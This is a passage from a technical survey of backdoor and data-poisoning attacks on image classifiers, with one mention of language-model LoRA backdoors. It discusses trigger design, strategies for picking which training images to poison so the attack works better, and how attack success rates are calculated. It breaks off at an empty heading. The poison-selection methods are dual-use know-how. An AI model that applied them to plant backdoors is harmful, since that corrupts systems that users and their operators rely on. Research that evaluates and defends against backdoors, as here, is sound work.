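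To reach a given ASR, the trigger strength must scale as π^(−1/2) in the linear classifier but only as π^(−1/4) in the one with the extra feature. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the first case and about 3.2 times as strong in the second. In a simulation based on the statistics of MNIST 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned, the ASR was 97% with the extra feature and 15% without it. Neural networks are therefore easier to backdoor because they can learn new features, the same ability that makes them accurate.

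The required strength in this theory is proportional to 1/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where v is the trigger's direction. This is the same quantity as in *Checkerboard*, so triggers in low-variance directions can be weaker. The text of Seddik and Seddik's paper states the opposite, but the formula is clear and agrees with the other studies.

### Triggers as high frequencies

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) had earlier described much the same property in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the picture once to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. Natural images consist mostly of broad waves, and a wave's contribution falls roughly as 1/f², where f is its frequency. Zeng and colleagues found that all eight triggers they examined, including the BadNets white square and the Blended picture, added strong high frequencies.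 The square does so because its sharp edges require fine waves.

They didn't test SIG, which is itself a single wave. Its frequency, f = 6, is in the middle of the range, since 32 columns can hold at most 16 full waves. By the 1/f² rule, natural images vary about 36 times less at f = 6 than at f = 1. The neighbour differences calculated earlier give a ratio of 32, so the two methods give largely the same result about which stripes stand out.

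Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise altered images from their frequencies, and it caught 90.5% of the BadNets images on CIFAR-10. The same approach applied to pixel values caught 1.4%. The results show that the patch leaves a distinctive trace in the frequencies, but they don't show that a backdoored network relies on that trace.

Another of their experiments suggests that high frequencies aren't necessary. Simple patterns with those frequencies filtered out had an average ASR of 75.5%. A smooth trigger that they computed using an already trained classifier had a final ASR of 97.3%, with 10% of the images poisoned. Its ASR had reached about 95% after one pass through the training data, when the network still classified fewer than 30% of its training images correctly. A trigger can therefore be easy to learn either because it is rare in natural images or because it resembles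 something that networks already respond to.

### Triggers as ordinary features

That second possibility makes it harder to define what a trigger is. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on these images tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added. But a collection could also contain many cats in hats by chance, and the network would learn the same rule.

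Some features act as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else. In CIFAR-10, adding antlers to an image of an animal makes a network more likely to classify it as a deer.

Every defence must therefore make some assumption, for example that triggers are small or that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network. The frequency and separability accounts also make assumptions about what natural images look like. They suit triggers such as a white square or a chessboard, but not a hat on a cat, because the hat creates no unusual contrast between neighbouring pixels.

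Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much the network's output on images with that feature changes when the training set contains k + 1 examples of it instead of k. To estimate the strength of a red square added to 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. Their detection method flags the images that contain the strongest feature.

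They defend the assumption by noting that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's. This is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever gives an attacker the most control over the network, but less convincing if the aim is to find tampered images. SIG stripes that succeed on only a quarter of victim images may well be weaker than many natural features, but the images containing them have still been tampered with.

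## How are the training images that receive the trigger chosen?

Most experimenters choose the images at random. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the default as giving every candidate image the same chance of receiving the trigger. Which images are candidates depends on the type of attack, and affects what the network learns about when the trigger should work.

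In an all-to-one dirty-label attack, the attacker usually chooses from all the images outside the target class. The trigger then appears on many kinds of object, so the network learns to respond to it whatever else the picture shows.

A source-specific attacker adds the trigger only to images from one class, as Gu and colleagues did when they put stickers on stop signs. The network could then learn that the sticker means "speed limit" on any sign, or only on a stop sign. Both rules fit the training set equally well unless it also contains other signs with the sticker and their correct labels. A high ASR on stop signs doesn't show which rule the network learned, so the experimenter would also have to test the sticker on other signs.

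A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to images of the target class. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) defines the default choice as a random subset of that class. If the target class is airplane, the stripes appear only on airplanes during training, and the network learns them as another feature of that class.

Whether to include the target class and whether to balance the classes are smaller choices that also affect the result. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) counts every training image as a candidate, including those of the target class. On CIFAR-10, about 50 of 500 randomly drawn images would then already have the target label, "airplane". Zhu and colleagues tested both choices with their own selection method and the BadNets patch on 0.216%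 of CIFAR-10. The ASR was 80.6% when they excluded the target class and took equal numbers from the other nine, 75.3% when they allowed the target class, and 71.5% when they also stopped balancing the classes.

Papers also differ in whether they keep the original images. Li, Xia and colleagues added the triggered copies to the full training set, while Zhu and colleagues replaced the originals with them. If the original stays, the network sees the same image twice, for example a plain frog labeled "frog" and the same frog with the trigger labeled "airplane". The two images differ only in the trigger, so 1% poisoning isn't quite the same attack in both papers.

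### Why some poisoned images matter more than others

If every poisoned image contributed equally to the attack, choosing images uniformly at random would be hard to improve on. Li, Xia and colleagues tested whether the contributions are equal by counting forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the network gives a poisoned image the attacker's label after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) but not after the next. For example, an image whose results over six epochs are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, wrong has two forgetting events.

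Researchers poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, on it. The network never forgot roughly 62% of the poisoned images. The researchers then removed poisoned images in different orders and measured the attack success rate again. Removing the least-forgotten images first barely changed the rate until about 60% of the poisoned images were gone. Removing the most-forgotten images first weakened the attack more than removing images at random.

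More than half of the poisoned images were therefore redundant, as expected if images that the model already gives the attacker's label have little effect on training. When Li, Xia and colleagues added more poisoned images, the number never forgotten grew in proportion, but the number forgotten more than once barely changed.

### Selection by forgetting events

An attacker could poison a very large set of images, count the forgetting events and keep the images with the most. But with so much poison, the network learns the trigger so easily that it forgets few images, and the counts no longer distinguish them well. Li, Xia and colleagues therefore searched in rounds:

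1. Draw 500 images at random and add the trigger.
2. Train a network from scratch on the poisoned data and count each poisoned image's forgetting events.
3. Discard the least-forgotten images and replace them with new random ones.
4. Repeat, for 15 rounds in total.

With a poisoning ratio of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, this search raised the average ASR over 16 training set-ups from 0.871 to 0.923. The gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the network and training settings. These figures, published in 2023, are for a dirty-label attack that blends a picture over the image, not for the patch or SIG.

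The attacker needs the training images, the trigger and a guess at how the victim will train. With only a quarter of the training set, the average ASR was 0.897, and the gain was about half as large as with the full set. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 15 rounds of 60 epochs come to 900 epochs before the victim's training begins. An improved version first discards the images on which the trigger most changes the gradient of the loss (how the loss responds to small changes in the pixels). It reached the same average of 0.923 in only two rounds.

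Li, Xia and colleagues tested whether the search worked only by favouring useful classes. When the target was "automobile", trucks made up 19.6% of the selected images, about twice their share of the dataset. But the improvement in ASR came from the choice of individual images rather than their classes. The selected images had an ASR of 92.2%, compared with 83.9% for a random draw with the same mix of classes and 83.4% for an ordinary random draw.

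The best images to poison also depend on the trigger, so nobody can draw up a single list of them for CIFAR-10. Images selected with a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger worked well with other triggers, but those selected with a picture of a rainbow-coloured tube did not.

### Selection by similarity

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, choose images without running trial attacks. They pass each image through an already trained network with and without the trigger, and compare the two sets of features using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They favour images whose features change least. If the trigger hardly changes a frog's features, the network would still classify the picture as a frog, so training it to answer "airplane" makes it rely on the small difference that the trigger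 makes.

However, the 500 most similar images gave a lower ASR than 500 random ones. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the most similar images also resemble one another. They instead drew 500 images at random from the 5,000 most similar. Li, Xia and colleagues likewise found that the gradient measure worked only as a coarse filter followed by a random draw.

Similarity selection worked slightly better than forgetting on one network and about equally well on another. With the BadNets patch on 1% of CIFAR-10, the average ASR over four training settings was:

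| Network | Random | Similarity | Forgetting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.1% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet18 | 94.2% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 98.5% |

The main advantage of similarity selection is speed. On one A100 graphics processor, it took 17 seconds, or 562 seconds including training the feature network, compared with 9,150 seconds for the forgetting search. The attacker can reuse the feature network for other triggers but would have to repeat the forgetting search for each one.

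Similarity selection also doesn't require the attacker to guess how the victim will train. It had a higher ASR than the forgetting search in 63 of 72 combinations of trigger, network and image processing on CIFAR-10. The forgetting search did better with the Blended trigger on VGG16, the network on which Li, Sun and colleagues had run it. They designed similarity selection only for dirty-label attacks, so these results provide little evidence about SIG in its usual form.

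### Learned selection

Zhu and colleagues select images with a mask over the training set. Each image has an entry mᵢ, which is 1 if the image receives the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. For a dirty-label attack, the training loss is the average over all images of

(1 − mᵢ)·ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + mᵢ·ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), t)

where ℓ is the loss on one image and yᵢ is its correct label. The method alternates between two steps. It trains a stand-in network for one epoch to reduce this loss, then changes the mask to make the loss as large as possible for that network. The number of poisoned images stays fixed. The idea is that a network which has learned the backdoor from difficult examples should also respond to the trigger on easier ones.

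In the second step, changing mᵢ from 0 to 1 replaces the loss ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) with ℓ(f(T(xᵢ)), t). The method subtracts the first loss from the second for every candidate and selects the images with the largest differences from each class. Suppose one frog image has a loss of 0.1 with its correct label and 5.0 with the trigger and the label "airplane", while another has losses of 1.5 and 3.0. The differences are 4.9 and 1.5, so the method ranks the first image higher.

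The attacker needs the training images, the trigger, the target class and a stand-in network, which can differ from the victim's. Zhu and colleagues used 15 rounds of one epoch each and calculated the losses after every round. The forgetting search in their comparison used 10 rounds of 60 epochs each, which is 40 times as much training.

The images were selected with a ResNet-18, and the attacks were tested on a ResNet-34. The table compares the dirty-label patch with clean-label SIG on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over three trials.

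| Poisoned images | Patch, random | Patch, forgetting | Patch, learned | SIG, random | SIG, forgetting | SIG, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 (0.108%) | 1.7% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 19.0% |
| 108 (0.216%) | 62.6% | 64.7% | 76.4% | 12.0% | 16.1% | 32.7% |
| 216 (0.432%) | 81.7% | 83.4% | 85.8% | 18.7% | 28.5% | 51.3% |
| 432 (0.864%) | 89.2% | 90.1% | 91.6% | 36.5% | 47.0% | 65.8% |

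Learned selection had the highest ASR in every row, but some of the smaller gaps are within the variation between trials. For SIG with learned selection on 108 images, the same paper reports 32.7% in this set of experiments and 41.3% in another. The 29-point gain for SIG at 432 images is much harder to explain by chance.

### When a hard image is an easy one

All of these methods are meant to find "hard" images, but "hard" means different things in different methods. The frog in the example above, with a loss of only 0.1, is easy to recognise and is hard only in the sense that it is very difficult to make the network classify it as an airplane. Zhu and colleagues found that their method tends to select images like this, which have distinctive patterns and are classified correctly with high confidence, while the forgetting search selects images that the network repeatedly misclassifies.

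The two papers disagree about whether images that the network often forgets are good ones to poison. In an experiment with the Blended trigger on 0.306% of CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues counted forgetting events for the images that each method had selected. They concluded that poisoned images with few forgetting events make the backdoor generalise better, which seems to contradict the removal experiment. The amount of poison may explain the difference. With 2,500 poisoned images, the network learns the trigger quickly, and only the few images it still forgets can add to what it has learned. With about 150, an image that the network keeps forgetting may never help it learn the trigger. Neither paper tests this explanation.

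### Why selection matters more with clean labels

In a dirty-label attack, even randomly chosen images are useful to the attacker because their labels are wrong. Random choice works less well in a clean-label attack. If the target class is airplane, it mostly selects ordinary airplanes, which the network can classify without learning the trigger. The network is more likely to learn the trigger from airplanes that it often mistakes for birds.

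*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* also argues that random selection has been good enough for dirty-label attacks but leaves room for improvement in clean-label ones. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) lists three classical ways to find hard target-class images: a large loss, a large gradient (the image would change the network's parameters a lot), and many forgetting events. To count forgetting events, the attacker trains a network on clean data and records how often each image goes from being classified correctly to being misclassified. One ordinary training run without the trigger is enough.

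In 2025, Wu, Sun and colleagues added the variety of wrong answers to this count. An airplane that the network mistakes for a bird, a ship and a truck scores higher than one it mistakes only for a bird. Their method gives each mistake a weight that is lower for more common kinds of mistake:

weight of wrong class k = 1 − log(1 + Nₖ) / Σ log(1 + N)

Here Nₖ is the number of mistakes into class k, and the sum covers all the wrong classes. If three wrong classes have totals of 999, 99 and 9 mistakes, their weights are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. Six mistakes into the most common class then give a score of 3, while two into each class give a score of 4.

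The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each selection rule when 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which is 10% of the target class, carry the trigger. The last trigger in the table reduces the number of shades of blue in the image.

| Selection rule | Patch | Blended | Fewer shades of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24% | 53.41% | 1.37% |
| Largest loss | 52.71% | 59.43% | 28.02% |
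| Largest gradient | 52.56% | 58.45% | 38.26% |
| Most forgetting events | 71.74% | 71.05% | 74.39% |
| Forgetting and variety, best version | 82.13% | 84.88% | 82.54% |

Selecting images by forgetting events nearly doubled the patch's success rate, a far larger gain than any in the dirty-label results for the same trigger at similar poisoning rates. The additional gain from variety is less certain, because the last row gives the best of four versions of the formula. For the patch, the four versions averaged 76.5%, and one reached 68.65%, which is lower than the result for forgetting events alone.

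The random baseline also varies between experiments. In another CIFAR-10 experiment at the same poisoning rate, Wu, Sun and colleagues report 20.47% attack success for the clean-label patch with random images and 70.03% with their selection method. Selection clearly helps, since the gain is 50 points here and 45 in the other experiment, but comparing the lower baseline from one experiment with the higher result from the other would overstate the gain as 62 points.

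Correct labels may not be the only reason that clean-label attacks gain so much from selection. Selection seems to help most when an attack is weak but still works some of the time, which is often true of clean-label attacks. A dirty-label attack that already has an ASR of 90% can gain at most 10 points. Zhu and colleagues also tested an all-to-all version of the patch attack, which has wrong labels but is harder to learn. With 0.432% of the images poisoned, learned selection raised its ASR from 39.9% to 67.0%.

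Selection also requires more candidate images than the attack will poison. On CIFAR-100, poisoning 0.99% of the dataset in a clean-label attack uses 495 of the target class's 500 images, and learned selection raised SIG's ASR only from 44.0% to 46.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues switched SIG to a dirty-label attack, and randomly chosen images gave an ASR of 92.8% at a similar poisoning rate. The two SIG results are not comparable because the labelling changed along with the dataset.

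### When the victim's algorithm chooses

In active learning, only the images that an algorithm picks for labelling enter the training set, so an attacker who adds triggers to unlabelled images can't be sure that the network will train on them. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* examines how the algorithm's selection rule affects the SIG attack.

The experiment started with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a pool of distorted images that it misclassified. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm selected 1% of the pool for labelling and continued training. The attacker added stripes with Δ = 50 and f = 6 to 0.5% of the pool, about 50 images, all from the target class. These stripes are 2.5 times as strong as the original SIG training stripes.

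Most active-learning rules select images about which the network is uncertain. Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, margin is the gap between its two highest probabilities, and least confidence selects images whose highest probability is low. The attacker started with high-entropy images, then searched for changes in blur, noise or brightness that made the network even less certain. The table gives the results without this search and after 15 search steps, averaged over ten target classes and three runs.

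| Algorithm's rule | Poison selected, no search | ASR, no search | Poison selected, after search | ASR, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 14.6% | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 21.0% | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 29.7% | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 27.1% | 95.8% | 48.2% |

The algorithm tended to select uncertain images, which helped the attacker considerably, because random selection would have left more than 90% of the poisoned images out of training. When the experimenters forced all the poisoned images into the first round, the ASR was 46.0%. They call this an estimated upper bound, but least-confidence selection slightly exceeded it.

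The backdoor probably contributes little to the 14.6% ASR for random choice. The ASR was already 11.5% after the first round, when the algorithm had selected less than one poisoned image on average.

This attacker needs the parameters of the network that makes the selection. When the experimenters prepared the images on a different network, the share of poisoned images selected and the ASR fell to about the level of random choice. The results also vary by dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, random choice gave ASRs between 51% and 74%, while the entropy rule gave at least 90%.

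### Comparing triggers fairly

Image selection can change which trigger looks better. In the clean-label results of Wu, Sun and colleagues, the Blended trigger beat the patch by 16 points when both used random images and by 3 points when each used its best selection. Comparing the patch on selected images with Blended on random images would put the patch 29 points ahead, while the reverse would put Blended 48 points ahead. A comparison of two triggers is therefore unfair if one study drew its images at random and the other selected them.

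Even when the same selection rule is used for both triggers, which trigger does better can depend on the rule. With randomly chosen images, the patch did far better than the reduced shades of blue, but with images chosen by forgetting events it did slightly worse. The active-learning study contains a similar reversal. When all the poison was forced into the first round, Turner and colleagues' attack had a higher ASR on CIFAR-10 than SIG (55.1% compared with 46.0%). When the entropy rule was used to choose among the optimised images, its ASR was much lower than SIG's (25.0% compared with 43.7%).

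Random draws are better for comparing the triggers themselves, provided that the experimenter repeats the draws. In the all-to-all patch attack with 0.432% of the images poisoned, the results of random draws had a standard deviation of 14 points over three trials, so a single draw could easily have put the attack well above or below another attack. Selected images instead show how much an attacker with the necessary data and computing time could achieve with each trigger. The experimenter should run the selection separately for each trigger, since images that suit one may not suit the other.

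## How is attack success rate defined and calculated?

Papers that report an attack success rate (ASR) differ in which images they test and what they count as a success, so the same network can score 50% under one definition and 55% under another.

For an all-to-one attack, the standard definition is the one that Turner and colleagues gave in 2019:

ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t]

Here y is the correct label of the test image x, and the vertical bar means "given that". To calculate the attack success rate, the experimenter takes the test images that don't belong to the target class, adds the trigger to each, and finds the share that the network assigns to the target class.

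T applies the trigger at its test strength, which can greatly affect the ASR. In one *Checkerboard* experiment, 20 CIFAR-10 training images carried the chessboard pattern at a strength of 4. The ASR was 37.5% when the test images carried the pattern at the same strength and 95.9% when the test strength was 10.

The table gives invented results for a network whose target class is "airplane". The experimenter has added the trigger to 100 test images from each of four classes.

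| Correct class | Labelled airplane | Labelled frog | Labelled truck | Labelled dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frog | 90 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck | 60 | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| Dog | 75 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

The standard ASR excludes the airplane row. Of the 300 other images, the network labels 90 + 60 + 75 = 225 as airplanes, so the ASR is 75%. The rate by class ranges from 60% for trucks to 90% for frogs.

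### Source-specific, all-to-all and untargeted attacks

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding backdoors in trained networks, covers several kinds of attack with one formula. It replaces the target label t with φ(y), the label the attacker wants for an image of class y, and counts a success when f(T(x)) = φ(y).

- In an all-to-one attack, φ(y) = t for every class.
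- In an all-to-all attack, φ(y) is usually the next class, y + 1, with the last class wrapping round to the first.
- In a source-specific attack, only images from the source class count as victims, and the attacker wants the label t for all of them.

If the attack in the table were source-specific, from frog to airplane, its ASR would be 90%. A source-specific ASR on CIFAR-10 uses 1,000 test images, compared with 9,000 for an all-to-one attack, and covers only one pair of classes. *Checkerboard* compares nine earlier attacks. It measures one of them, which is source-specific, only on its source class, and lists it separately because its ASR isn't directly comparable with the others.

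An all-to-all attack has no single target class to leave out of the ASR calculation, because the attacker always wants a label other than the correct one. The ASR is unlikely to be much higher than the clean accuracy, since the network still has to recognise the object.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label is a success. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting rate the misclassification rate. In the table, the network mislabels 235 of the 300 images that aren't airplanes, so the rate is 78.3%, slightly above the targeted ASR. The scoring doesn't always match the training. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* trains networks with an all-to-all scheme but counts any wrong answer as a success. If the attacker wanted a triggered 3 to become a 4 and the network answered 8, that would still count as a success.

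Ordinary errors inflate the misclassification rate much more than the targeted ASR. Yang and colleagues studied networks that a user adapts to a new task by learning a border of pixels to put around every image. One backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 94.9% of CIFAR-10 images with a white patch. Without the backdoor, the same network misclassified 49.2% of images with the patch and 48.4% without it, so the patch raised its error rate by less than one percentage point.

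Popovic and colleagues also use a smoothed ASR. Their method searches for hidden triggers by altering a candidate pattern in small steps. A small improvement may not change the label of any test image, which leaves the ordinary ASR unchanged, but the smoothed ASR reflects it. The correlation between the two measures was 0.9998. The smoothed ASR is useful for guiding a search, but there is no reason to report it instead of the ordinary ASR.

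### Leaving out images the network already gets wrong

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* counts only images that the backdoored network classifies correctly without the trigger:

ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t and f(x) = y]

Suppose the network in the table correctly classified 270 of the 300 victim images before the experimenter added the trigger, and classified 198 of those 270 as airplanes afterward. The ASR is then 198/270 = 73.3%. This excludes the other 27 successes, which were on images the network had already misclassified.

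The paper uses this rule to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor. The rule works well for untargeted attacks, where every ordinary error would otherwise count as a success. But it doesn't exclude errors that a network without a backdoor would also make because the trigger hides part of the object.

The rule also makes networks harder to compare, because each one has its own set of victim images. A network that recognises only half of the test images is tested on the easier half, while a more accurate network is also tested on many of the harder ones.

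### Robust accuracy

In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network still assigns to their correct class. In the table, the network correctly classifies 7 frogs, 38 trucks and 20 dogs, or 65 of the 300 victim images (21.7%).

The ASR of 75% and the robust accuracy of 21.7% add up to 96.7%. The network gives the remaining 3.3% of images a label that is neither correct nor the attacker's target, such as the five dogs it labels as frogs. A low ASR therefore doesn't mean that the network classifies triggered images correctly.

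Wu and colleagues looked at this remainder after applying defences to backdoored networks. It increased with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. They suggest that more classes make it harder to recover the correct label. Ordinary error probably contributes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where clean accuracy without an attack was only 71% and 58%. Ordinary error can't explain why the remainder was larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, because clean accuracy was higher on GTSRB (98% compared with 94%).

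ASR and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100% if both exclude the target class. If both include it, a triggered airplane that the model classifies as "airplane" counts towards both. Over all 400 images in the table, the ASR would then be 80.8% and the robust accuracy 40.8%, for a total of 121.5% before rounding.

### Which images count as victims

Some definitions of ASR include the target class. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues define it over the whole test set, as do Popovic and colleagues.

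CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in the target class and 9,000 in the other nine classes. If an attack succeeds on half of the 9,000, its standard ASR is 50%. If the network also labels all 1,000 triggered target images as t, including them gives 5,500 successes out of 10,000, or 55%. With the target class included, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10%, because every correct answer on that class would count as a successful attack.

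In general,

ASR over all images = (1 − π)·ASR + π·q

where π is the target class's share of the test images and q is the share of triggered target images that the network labels as t. The table shows the effect when the classes are equally common and q is 100%.

| Standard ASR | All images, 10 classes | All images, 100 classes | All images, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
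| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Popovic and colleagues include the target class so that the number of victim images is the same whichever class is the target. They note that this makes little difference when the ASR is close to 100%. Weak attacks on ten-class datasets are common, though, and the choice matters for them.

Published results sometimes suggest whether the experimenters counted images that already belonged to the target class. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any triggered images and reported a clean accuracy of 93.0% and an ASR of 10.2%, with "automobile" as the target class. If the ASR calculation had left out the automobiles, the network would have labelled a tenth of the other images as automobiles, even though it misclassified only 7% of clean images. Automobiles make up a tenth of the dataset, so they probably account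 for most of the 10.2%.

The results in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* seem to include the target class too, although the paper's formula excludes it. In one task, the network takes an image of a handwritten digit and a second digit given as a number, and outputs their product. One trigger failed to create a backdoor, and its ASR was 19.0% when the target answer was 0, 3.8% when it was 24 and 0% when it was 13. These rates match how often the target was the correct answer, since 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits have the product 0, four have the product 24 and none has the product 13. If the calculation had left out the target class, the second digit would never be 0, so a random guess at the first digit would give the product 0 only 10% of the time, not 19%. The 19.0% is therefore probably not evidence of a backdoor.

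A different mismatch can make ASR too low. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) counts successes only on images that are from outside the target class and that the original network did not already assign to that class, but it divides by the size of the whole test set. With ten equally common classes, even a perfect attack could score no more than 90%.

#### Averaging over classes

Leaving out classes on which the attack works badly affects the ASR more than any of these choices. Suppose an attack has an ASR of 80% on seven classes and 30% on eight others, with the same number of images in each class. The average over all 15 classes is (7 × 80 + 8 × 30)/15 = 53%, but the average over the best seven is 80%. Barni and colleagues averaged over the best seven of 15 classes in their SIG tests on traffic signs.

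When classes differ in size, the attack success rate also depends on whether images or classes are weighted equally. If an attack succeeds on 90% of a class with 750 images and 30% of a class with 60, averaging the two class rates gives 60%, while pooling the images gives 693 successes out of 810, or 86%. Both methods are reasonable, but a paper should state which it uses.

### The clean-model rate

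Some triggered images would receive the target label even without poisoning. Their share is the ASR of a network trained on clean data, measured with the same trigger, target class and victim images. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls this rate the "ASR-Baseline"; here it is called the clean-model rate, r.

In October 2026, Dey and Islam measured how often a clean network, one without a backdoor, assigns triggered images to the target class in source-specific attacks on CIFAR-10. Their network labelled 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. Dey and Islam conclude that attack success rates for different pairs of classes are not comparable without the clean network's rate for each pair.

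Two simple measures take the clean-model rate, r, into account. The difference, ASR − r, is the number of percentage points the poisoning added. The rescaled rate, (ASR − r)/(1 − r), estimates how often the backdoor works on images that would not have received the target label anyway. The table gives both measures for Dey and Islam's attacks and for two attacks from *Checkerboard*, which had a clean-model rate of 5.2% on CIFAR-10.

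| Attack | ASR | Clean-model rate | Difference | Rescaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.6 points | 99.7% |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 6.1% | 88.6 points | 94.3% |
| Chessboard, 20 poisoned images | 95.7% | 5.2% | 90.5 points | 95.5% |
| Chessboard, 1 poisoned image | 74.4% | 5.2% | 69.2 points | 73.0% |

The adjustment matters most for weak attacks. If the ASR is 12% and the clean-model rate is 10%, the difference is 2 points and the rescaled rate is 2.2%, so most of the apparent success is ordinary error.

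The rescaled rate assumes that the backdoored network assigns to the target class every image that the clean network already assigns to it. If the backdoor works on a share b of the remaining images, then ASR = r + (1 − r)b, so b = (ASR − r)/(1 − r). But poisoning can also change a network's ordinary errors, so the assumption may not hold. If the ASR falls below r, the formula gives a negative number, which makes no sense as a share. The difference, ASR − r, requires only that the two networks differ in nothing but the poison and chance variation between training runs.

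Testing the clean and backdoored networks on the same triggered images avoids the assumption. If the clean network labels 61 of 1,000 triggered dog images as cats, the experimenter can count how many of the other 939 the backdoored network labels as cats.

A clean-model rate applies only to the trigger used to measure it. *Checkerboard* reports an ASR of 5.2% for clean networks and 0.36% for a weak SIG attack in the same table, but the clean networks were tested with the chessboard and the SIG networks with stripes. Subtracting one rate from the other would wrongly suggest that the SIG poison made the network almost 5 points more resistant to the attack. The clean-model rate also depends on the dataset. With the chessboard, it was 0.07% on CIFAR-100 and 0.01% on two other datasets.

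The clean-model rate can also show whether a stronger test trigger raises the ASR through the backdoor or just by making images harder to recognise. Making the chessboard 1.5 times as strong at test time raised the ASR of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks from 95.7% to 99.8%. The clean-model rate stayed at 5.2%, so the increase must come from the backdoor.

### Sampling error

An ASR measured on a limited number of test images is an estimate of how the attack would do on new ones. If n is the number of victim images, the standard error of the estimate is

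√(ASR(1 − ASR)/n)

At an ASR of 90%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 victim images and 0.3 points with 9,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it covers roughly 88% to 92% with 1,000 images and 89.4% to 90.6% with 9,000.

When every attack succeeds, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. A common rule of thumb in that case puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 1 − 3/n. If all 1,000 attacks succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 99.7%.

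### Training the network again

The sampling error describes only the network tested. A number called the seed determines the network's random starting parameters and the random order in which training processes the images. A new seed produces a different network and often changes which images are randomly chosen for poisoning. Wu and colleagues note that the ASR often fluctuates considerably when experimenters repeat an attack with newly chosen poisoned images.

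The ASR of a strong attack tends to vary little between runs. Dey and Islam's truck-to-deer attack had a mean ASR of 99.73% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. After a defence reduced the mean ASR of the dog-to-cat attack to 24.3%, the standard deviation was 2.5 points. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for that mean is about 18% to 31%.

ASR varies far more between runs when an attack only sometimes works. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* put a BadNets patch on 10% of the training images for its multiplication task. When the target answer was 13, an ordinary neural network had a mean ASR of 59.9% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 48.9 points. Three runs at 99.9% and two at 0% would give exactly these figures. If that is what happened, no run had an ASR near 60%, and a single run would have made the attack look either perfect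 or useless. The individual results are more informative here than the mean and standard deviation.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model. With 18 to 22 poisoned examples, mean attack success rose from 46% to 69%, and the standard deviation over three seeds was 14 to 22 points. Once the mean exceeded 90%, the standard deviation was at most 6.4 points. The paper attributes the variation at low counts to the choice of examples, since some random draws of 22 produced a working backdoor and others did not. The details may differ for image classifiers, but any attack's success rate can vary more when its mean is near 50% than when it is near 99%.

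ASR can also depend on when training stops. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies attacks on models that several organisations train together, each holding different information about the same cases. The ASR of one attack changed substantially from one epoch to the next, so the attack could look successful just because training ended at a favourable epoch. Choosing the epoch with the highest ASR after seeing the results would make this worse. It is better to fix the stopping point in advance or show the ASR over the last several epochs.

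### What a complete report contains

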